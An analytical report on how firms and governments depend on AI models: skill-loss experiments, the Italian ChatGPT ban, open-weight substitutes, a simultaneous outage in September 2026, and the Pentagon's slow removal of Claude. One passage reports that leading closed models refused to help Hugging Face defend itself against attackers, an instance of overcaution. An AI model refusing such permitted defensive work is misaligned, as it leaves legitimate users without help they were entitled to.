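The evidence about beginners comes from a small randomised experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance.

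The widest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. A firm needs this skill to check code that an AI system has written. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been more curious programmers. The quiz also came only minutes later, so it doesn't show what anyone would know after a year in the job.

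*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments on simpler tasks. In the first, people solved 12 problems with fractions, and some had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. Weak participants could easily reach 3 with an assistant, which made the comparison unfair to the AI group.

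Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of ability before anyone had help. The AI group got 71 per cent right and the control group 77, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76 per cent right and the control group 89. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8 per cent against 1.

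People do not forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, but a lack of practice or effort could explain the result, because the control group had practised more just before the test and the others had just become used to instant answers. Pay did not depend on getting the answers right, which would make giving up more tempting than it is at work. In the second experiment, people who asked the assistant for answers scored lowest afterwards, at 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints scored 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. These people had also chosen for themselves how to use the assistant, so the gap may reflect differences between the people in each group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people immediately, so they cannot tell whether the effect lasts even until the next day.

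### When access disappears

The insurer's staff would face a more abrupt change than a test without help. Italy provided a large natural experiment in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the activity of GitHub users in Italy with that of users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in all. Over the first two working days of the block, they found no systematic effect on the output of experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to record any productive activity on a given day, and the quality of their work rose.

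Their explanation is that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down, since they may have spent hours repairing its faulty code. Over a slightly longer period the gain shrank, and experienced users closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. By then some Italians also seemed to be getting around the block with virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

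Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (*Beyond Code*, 2025) studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Having it had raised productivity most among less experienced users. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the damage, because programming proceeds in cycles of design, writing, testing and feedback. Both results could be true if beginners got more done in the first days and then got stuck on problems they could not solve alone. The two teams also used different comparison countries and counted different activities, either of which could explain part of the gap.

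Neither result shows much about dependence, because Italy banned ChatGPT only four months after OpenAI released it, when it was still unreliable. Italian programmers had learned to work without it and had hardly had time to forget how, and no company had yet reorganised a department around it. The data also cover everyone on GitHub, including people who had never used ChatGPT, which dilutes any effect.

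*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to do without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long things would take. A junior developer admitted to being "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some participants avoided asking colleagues for help for fear of being a nuisance.

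Participants also understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and felt more strongly that it was theirs. All ten said that language models had held back their skills, but Oh and colleagues think the difficulties arose because people had arranged their work around a tool that was always there, not because they had lost skills. The study may understate dependence. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

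A 2026 laboratory experiment separated the effect of expecting help from any loss of skill. It randomly assigned 71 American undergraduates to work without AI, to use ChatGPT throughout, or to be promised ChatGPT and then denied it by a staged technical fault. Students who were denied the promised help wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected any. When they were later allowed to revise their answers using an "advanced AI model" that, unknown to them, gave wrong answers, they were also more likely to accept its mistakes. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these students were less able to begin with, so the broken promise probably caused these effects. The results are preliminary and come from groups of about two dozen, but they suggest that when several providers fail together, as they did on 3 September 2026, staff may trust whichever system comes back first.

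The studies' results differ largely because they measured different things. The Italian data covered the output of a whole population that had barely begun to use AI. The Korean diaries recorded how heavy users felt, and the laboratory experiment measured the shock of an unexpected failure within a single session. The effect of losing the tool also depends on what people have to do while it is unavailable. A programmer can leave a difficult bug until next week, and several of the Korean participants waited for the study to end, but the insurer could wait a day or two at most.

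### From people to organisations

Most of the evidence about AI comes from studies of individuals that lasted between 15 minutes and a few months. None of these studies measured how long a department like the insurer's, after relying on AI for three years, would need to resume its old work. The claim that organisations forget through using AI is therefore largely an inference from these short studies and from older cases in which organisations lost knowledge for other reasons.

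Fogbank is clear evidence that an organisation can lose a process when its staff leave and its records are thin. The programming trial makes it plausible that beginners who hand their work to AI learn less, though it measured learning with a quiz rather than over a career. The evidence is weakest for the danger people discuss most, that experienced professionals become less skilled. The insurer's problem does not depend on such a decline, because a company can also forget how to do its work when experts leave with their skills intact and it has trained nobody to replace them.

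Losing the ability to judge a system's output is probably the most serious stage, and it has the least direct evidence. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how it could happen. As professionals delegate more, they become less able to evaluate a situation independently or to step in when the system fails. They may also lose confidence in their own expertise and defer to conclusions that merely look well supported. The paper synthesises earlier literature and presents no new data, but its account fits the debugging result. It also suggests that a deployer may not notice its own decline because the people who would have to notice it are losing the ability to do so.

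*AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the broadest version of the argument. Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" in a wider sense than economists do, to mean that people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills and the ability to function without it, which leaves them vulnerable if AI becomes unavailable or someone tampers with it. They see this happening to individuals, societies and nations, and warn that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They think AI safety researchers have concentrated on making systems behave as people intend and on regulating AI's social effects, and have neglected the risk of dependence.

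A language model that answered every letter correctly would still leave an insurer without clerks, and might do so faster than a less accurate one, since nobody would see a reason to keep any. One insurer that has forgotten how to handle claims can hire people from its competitors. If all insurers automated in the same decade, there would be nobody to hire, because each company, sensibly saving money, would have cut the staff that the others were counting on.

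Kim and colleagues rely on detailed scenarios, which can illustrate how such a loss might unfold but not how likely it is. Their claim that it is already under way in societies and nations goes well beyond what the experiments have measured. They also warn that such dependence could become irreversible, but the older cases suggest that it may be reversible. The United States learned to make Fogbank again, though it had the money, a national laboratory and a year to spare.

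## How good are the available substitutes?

If the insurer had to stop using its language model, it would probably look for another one, because it could not wait a year for new clerks to learn the job. It would have far fewer models to choose from than are on the market, since the replacement would have to take over 600 letters a day at a week's notice. OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many models, had listed more than 650 of them by December 2025, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

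### Five tests

A substitute must be good enough, permitted and available in time. For it to be available in time, the supplier needs enough computing capacity for a new customer, and the customer needs to have the system connected, tested and running before the old one stops. Whatever disabled the old system must not also disable the new one. These five tests (capability, permission, capacity, delivery time and independence) are worth assessing separately because a model can do very well on one and fail all the others.

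The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched such a model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Suppose the insurer was then using a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, and its regulator gave it a week to stop using AI services run by Chinese firms. Kimi K3 could almost certainly have handled the letters. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that it came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of realistic office projects.

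It would not have been permitted, because Moonshot is also Chinese. The regulator in this example is invented, but Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government placed a similar restriction on its own administration that July. Some organisations rule out Chinese models even without a ban. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that several people said their employers could not use such models for branding or compliance reasons.

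Capacity would have been a problem even without the regulator. Within days of the launch, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because its computers could not meet demand.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so the insurer might have satisfied the regulator by running a copy on its own machines. At launch, however, Moonshot had scheduled the release of the weights but not yet published them. The weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more accelerators (specialised chips that run AI models) in its configuration for Kimi K3. Other guidance starts at eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla concluded that most holders of the weights cannot run them, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The insurer could hardly have bought, installed and tested such equipment in a week.

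Whether a substitute is independent of the system it replaces depends on what went wrong. The rule that removed DeepSeek would also have removed Moonshot's service, but a fire at DeepSeek's data centre would not have. Faults in a model's behaviour may be harder to escape. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract answers from Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3. If it did, a deployer that left Claude because of a fault in its behaviour might find the same fault in Kimi.

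Even the strongest models can be unsuitable substitutes if they are not permitted to do the task. When attackers struck Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it tried to use leading closed models in its defence, but their built-in safeguards made them refuse. It used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes the episode. Limits on which models are permitted can also leave a customer relying on one model when many are on the market, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

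### Customers who move

Market shares on OpenRouter change fast, which suggests that switching costs do not hold customers there firmly in place. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of the traffic that month, up from about 30 per cent in September, and none of them existed in February.

This is good evidence against lock-in to a particular version of a model, but weaker evidence against lock-in to a provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models hardly fell. These customers changed models but stayed with Anthropic. The programmers in Kim's study of retired models did much the same, with only 8 per cent of their migrations going to another company.

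In a fast-growing market, a group of models can also lose share without losing customers. Between January and July 2026, the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 to 23 per cent, but traffic to those models nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Most of the fall in share could have come from new work starting on cheaper models, while little existing work moved. Some firms did switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

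Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, controlling for their Intelligence Index scores, age, maker and a few technical features. They found that open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than comparable closed models, which the paper rounds to 90 per cent. The 87 per cent figure comes from the natural logarithm of the price, which was 2.00 lower for open-weight models (e⁻² is about 0.135).

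Most customers nevertheless paid the higher price. Open-weight models had about 25 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, 45 per cent in August and 25 per cent again in December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may not capture real differences in quality, or that customers may value open-weight models less because of concerns about privacy, support or reputation. Switching costs could be another reason. The discount shows that cheap alternatives exist, but not how many firms could use them.

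The saving is also smaller for the best open-weight models. Artificial Analysis paid 29 per cent less to run its full set of tests on Kimi K3 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57 per cent less than on Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was the slowest of the six models compared, at less than half the speed of either of those two. A deployer that needs a model nearly as good as the leading closed ones can expect a saving closer to these figures than to 90 per cent.

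### Firms that rely on one model

Demirer and colleagues studied firm-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sells access to AI models. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model. The share using several rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. But among firms that used at least two models in June 2025, most put more than 90 per cent of their usage on one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that most were trying out other models rather than relying on them.

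Such a trial would give the insurer only limited protection. Suppose it sent 570 of its 600 daily letters to its main model and 30 to another company's. If the main model became unavailable, the insurer would already have a contract, a completed security review and working prompts for the other one. But it would have to send that model 20 times the usual load, without knowing whether the provider could handle that.

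The Azure figures may overstate or understate how exposed firms are. Almost all the models in wide use on Azure came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two of them could still have only one source and lose both at once. But Microsoft cannot see what its customers buy from Amazon or Google, and some firms that seemed to use one model must have had another elsewhere. A Mozilla report from July 2026 offers limited evidence of this. It found that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent used open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. If both figures describe the same enterprises, at least 30 per cent used both kinds. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the figures don't show how much the enterprises used each kind.

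More recent data on individual firms would help, but the journal version of the paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), does not seem to include any. Its abstract repeats the findings on turnover and the 90 per cent discount, names OpenRouter as the only data source, and does not mention multi-homing.

A firm may use a single model because it prefers it, not because it is locked in. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that demand for some models persisted to a degree even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy and new models gain users within weeks. In the spring of 2025, programmers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost more ($3 against $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4 per cent against 72.9). Fradkin could not tell whether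 Claude had qualities that the test missed, worked better with programmers' tools or just had a stronger brand. Popular coding applications used a mixture of models, but each application's total combines many users, who may each have had one favourite.

### Why OpenRouter's customers move more easily

OpenRouter is designed to make switching between models easy. Its customers write their software for one standard interface and can then call hundreds of models through it. They can also name a fallback model and set the conditions under which it takes over. A customer can try a rival model with no new contract and hardly any new code.

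The customers are also unusual. Most develop applications for phones and websites, and they are disproportionately young and start-up-oriented. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage, and a programmer can often see within minutes whether a new model's code works. These customers also chose a service built for switching, so they were probably readier to switch than most firms before they joined. *State of AI*, which OpenRouter staff wrote with an investment firm, infers "low switching friction" from how quickly new open-weight models gain users. That may well be true of OpenRouter, but the insurer would still have to test its prompts on old letters, satisfy its compliance department and warn its customers if the replies would change.

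In a 2026 IBM survey of 1,000 executives, 71 per cent said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. IBM has a commercial interest in that answer. It uses its own open-weight Granite models to sell consulting and software, as @IT notes, and firms that fear being tied to another vendor are likely customers. The survey also measured what executives expect, which may differ from what happens when a firm tries to move. Those who have never moved may overestimate the difficulty, or overlook the approvals they would need. The survey also asked about changing a vendor or a model together, although one change may take an afternoon and the other a year.

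The survey and the market data can both be right, because switching between the same two models may take a start-up a day and a bank months. The insurer's position is more like the bank's, but OpenRouter's data mainly describe start-ups.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models offer the most independence from a provider, but deployers give up some quality by choosing one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time, then finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

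The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the result can depend as much on the date of measurement as on the method.

Other comparisons cover particular abilities. The research group Epoch AI looked at cybersecurity in October 2026, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had done so in July, using both short, separate problems and simulated attacks on whole networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mozilla estimated the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and others with secret ones.

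| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American model | 177 days |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on the AI Security Institute | Short cybersecurity problems | About 4 months |
| The Decoder, on the AI Security Institute | Simulated network attacks | About 7 months |
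| *How far behind are open models?* | Published benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates and abilities. The larger gap on secret benchmarks suggests that scores on published questions overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers train them on similar material. The AI Security Institute treats its result for network attacks as weaker evidence because it ran few scenarios. It also could not tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

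For the insurer, a lag of three months or even ten would hardly matter. It bought its language model three years ago, and today's open-weight models are far better than anything on sale then. Much other work is similarly undemanding. In December 2025 the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on the Intelligence Index, but 90 per cent of the traffic went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The models used for translation averaged 0.32, and those used for programming averaged 0.51. RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough, and thinks that open-weight models reached that point by July 2026 at the latest.

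The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more in competitive work. A bank's security team needs to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers do, and if the attackers have the newest closed models, a team using a model with the abilities of six months ago may lose. The gap also matters to a firm that has reorganised its work around something only the latest models can do, such as completing a long programming job unattended. If the gap stays the same, such a firm would have to wait roughly the length of the lag before an open-weight model could take over.

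Most of these comparisons use models that somebody else hosts on large machines. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points lower on the Intelligence Index than the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored about 23 points lower. So an insurer that wants to run a model in its own building gives up more than three months of progress. It could instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company and keep some independence. In late 2025, at least ten companies hosted each of 14 open-weight models, whereas most closed models had only one host.

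National rules could suddenly widen the gap. The White House hinted in late July 2026 that it might stop American companies from using Chinese models, and more than 200 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that August were Chinese open-weight models. A firm that had tested three of them as backups could lose all three to one decision. By Raschka's measure, an American firm without access to Chinese models would have to fall back on Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the best closed models rather than three.

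### When several providers fail together

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at once on 3 September 2026, which exposed the same weakness among closed models. Walker (2026) noted that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages at AI companies are common but that it was unusual for all three to fail together. Downdetector, which collects complaints from users, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT alone.

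The companies gave separate explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it said it fixed within about an hour. xAI's failure began at SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the problem with Claude, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*, but the company published no detailed account of the cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the providers may have shared a dependency that outsiders cannot see.

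The timing gives some support to the idea that the outages coincided by chance. ChannelNews reported that Grok began to fail about an hour and a half before ChatGPT, although Downdetector recorded the surges in complaints within roughly half an hour of each other. Anthropic's use of SpaceX computers could link Claude's failure to Grok's, but it is harder to see how a problem in Memphis would cause a routing error at OpenAI.

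Services without any common supplier can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If three services were each down for 1 per cent of the year at random, all three would be down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If the same downtime fell at random within only the busiest quarter of the hours, when traffic is heaviest and engineers are making changes, the overlap would be about eight minutes a year, 16 times as long. Customers who leave a failed service may also overload the next one, as new customers overloaded Moonshot in July, though nobody has shown that this happened on 3 September.

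Google's Gemini fared better that morning. Some users complained of errors, but Google never confirmed a general outage. Its status page did report trouble with newly created access keys, according to International Business Times, so an insurer that signed up that morning might have received a key that did not work. One that had set up and tested Gemini a month earlier could probably have moved its letters there.

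## Why did the Pentagon take seven months to stop using Claude?

When leaders of the US Department of Defense decided in February 2026 to stop using Claude, the department had no tested backup model on its classified networks. The leaders allowed six months for the phase-out, so most of the delay was planned, but the department overran by about five weeks and announced on 5 October that it had finished.

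### A dispute over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their later dispute. In autumn 2025, they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

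The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. Its spokesman denied that it wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, feared that Claude might stop working during a mission. Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

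On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company publicly refused on the 26th. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds, and that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for no more than six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

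News reports and court papers give several dates for Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk because it happened in steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and signed it on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon told the public on 5 March (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The court dates her memo to 5 March, but journalists who saw it say 6 March. Her deadline therefore fell on 1 or 2 September, a few days after Hegseth's six-month deadline.

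Many civilian agencies acted much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. Three days after the order, the health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude. The court record shows when these agencies cut off access, but contains little about what happened to the work they had used it for.

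The Pentagon could probably have blocked Claude just as quickly. Only the Pentagon could have done so, because Anthropic could not reach or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. But the Pentagon didn't yet know how much it would lose. Just before the order, it was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used the model.

### What held Claude in place

The Pentagon mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the defence technology company Palantir. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other data, which then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, according to the BBC, though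 Claude could not fire a weapon itself.

The Pentagon had difficulty replacing Claude because of what people had built around it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called replacing the model itself "simple". But Maven relied on prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters article in Military Times. Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers stood to lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Operators would also have to change how they fed data into the models and reconsider how they shared it with intelligence agencies that also used Claude.

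Any replacement then had to be approved. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Other contractors and officials gave lower figures. Before the order, Defense One's sources expected the military to be without a comparable tool on its classified networks for at least three months, and said a full replacement could take a year or more. These were all forecasts by people who knew the approval process, some of whom sold services to the Pentagon.

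Lost knowledge seems to have mattered less. One official said that staff were now doing some of Claude's work, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. The official thought this wasteful, but it shows that those staff could still do the work without Claude, which is unsurprising after less than two years of using it. Returning to manual work was probably harder for target analysis. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that had once taken days. Even if analysts remembered how to do that work by hand, there might be far too few of them to keep up.

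They did have to learn the faults of a new model, which worried Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University.

The most serious obstacle early on was the lack of a substitute. By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but its classified networks had only two large models, and Claude was the only leading model of the two. A defence official told Defense One that Claude had been the easiest to install there because the Pentagon bought much of its cloud computing from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The other three companies relied mainly on different clouds.

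OpenAI agreed to supply the classified networks within hours of Trump's order, but the Pentagon took much longer to get a working replacement. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

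Many users also thought the alternatives were worse. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question. According to the contractor, the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had only just persuaded operators to trust AI. People tend to prefer the tool they know, so these complaints are weak evidence about quality, but they help explain why some staff were in no hurry to switch.

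Lockheed Martin, which makes much of the Pentagon's equipment, expected "minimal impacts" from the same ban because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work. The company said this in the first week to reassure its customers. But Michael took a similar view in September, when he said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

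### The exemption for work with no alternative

Davies's memo allowed that some units might not manage without Claude. She would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and where "no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, adds that she would do so only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

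In the memo, Davies also told officials to start with the systems that support the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. An organisation trying to avoid disruption would normally leave those until last and practise on less important systems. Starting with critical systems makes sense if the supplier is a threat, but it meant that the units with the strongest case for an exemption came first.

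Contractors also had to certify, by the 180-day deadline, that they no longer used Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify them of this requirement. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because a contractor might struggle to show that its software contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

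There is no public report that Davies granted any exemptions, but approvals for classified work might well stay secret. By Michael's own account, about a tenth of the classified work had not moved by 10 September, more than a week after the deadline. Under the memo, that work needed an exemption, so either Davies had granted some that nobody reported or the department had let the deadline slip.

In the nearest known case, the White House bypassed the memo. In May, its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, to keep using an advanced Anthropic model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, attributes the decision to a shortage of chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, but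 the classified data centres did not have enough of them. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also didn't cover the NSA.

So the agency had no substitute, even though a capable rival model existed and its parent department had a contract for it. More funding could not fix this quickly, because Congress still had to agree to the $9 billion request that the White House had approved, and the cloud companies would then need a long time to build the data centres.

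Anthropic and the government were also finalising a classified NSA contract that would prevent the model from being used on Americans' data, a limit similar to one of the two that had started the dispute. The officials told the newspaper that the intelligence agencies were comfortable with such limits because they were already restricted by law.

The NSA may also have wanted Mythos because the model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The agency was already using it in April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and one of the outlet's sources said that its use was spreading within the department. At the time, government lawyers were telling the courts that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

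### Conflicting accounts of the last month

According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael told journalists at a defence conference that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Claude. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He also said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster.

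Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before 5 October for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They said that its use was widespread and that it was embedded in Maven. The BBC put this to the Pentagon, which replied that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The Pentagon gave almost the same sentence to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

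The two sides may disagree partly because they were counting different things. Michael did not say whether his 90 per cent referred to systems, users or requests, and a tenth of the systems could account for much of the use. His figure is also consistent with some use of Claude in late September. The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. If Palantir had replaced Claude there months earlier, the BBC's sources were wrong or out of date, or they meant a part of the platform that Michael did not count.

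Neither side is a fully reliable source. Michael had led the failed negotiations and had good reason to present the move as quick and popular. The BBC spoke to contractors and former officials, most of them anonymous, and the former officials may not have known about recent events. Somebody in the department was probably still using Claude at the end of September, since several people said so and the Pentagon did not claim to have finished the move until 5 October. It is unclear whether Claude was still in use in Maven.

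Michael's remark about users doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints from March. The models had changed in the meantime, and people who dreaded a new tool may have come to like it. But he was passing on other people's opinions and gave no test results.

Another official at the same conference told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official did not complain about the models on GenAI.mil, but blamed GenAI.mil itself, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox. For this official, a model as good as Claude would not have been a substitute until the department built better software around it.

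### War, lawsuits and hopes of a reversal

The delay may have had causes other than dependence. The war began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and few commanders would choose to change their intelligence tools during a campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations.

The war made dependence on Claude more dangerous, so the two explanations are hard to separate. An interruption that would have been a nuisance in January could have led to deaths in March. If the Pentagon had already approved and tested a second model on its classified networks, it could have switched during the war with much less risk. Even in peacetime, with only Claude installed, it would have had to rebuild the Maven workflows and certify the replacements. The war probably made the move take longer, but there is no way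 to tell by how much.

The lawsuits gave people a reason to wait, though they never obliged the Pentagon to keep Claude. Hegseth had made designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). The court said in its *Order* (2026) that a suspension would force the military to prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during a war, although the Pentagon was already choosing to prolong them for up to six months.

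Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and that the company was not a supply chain risk under the law before her, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so the ruling still allowed it to remove Claude.

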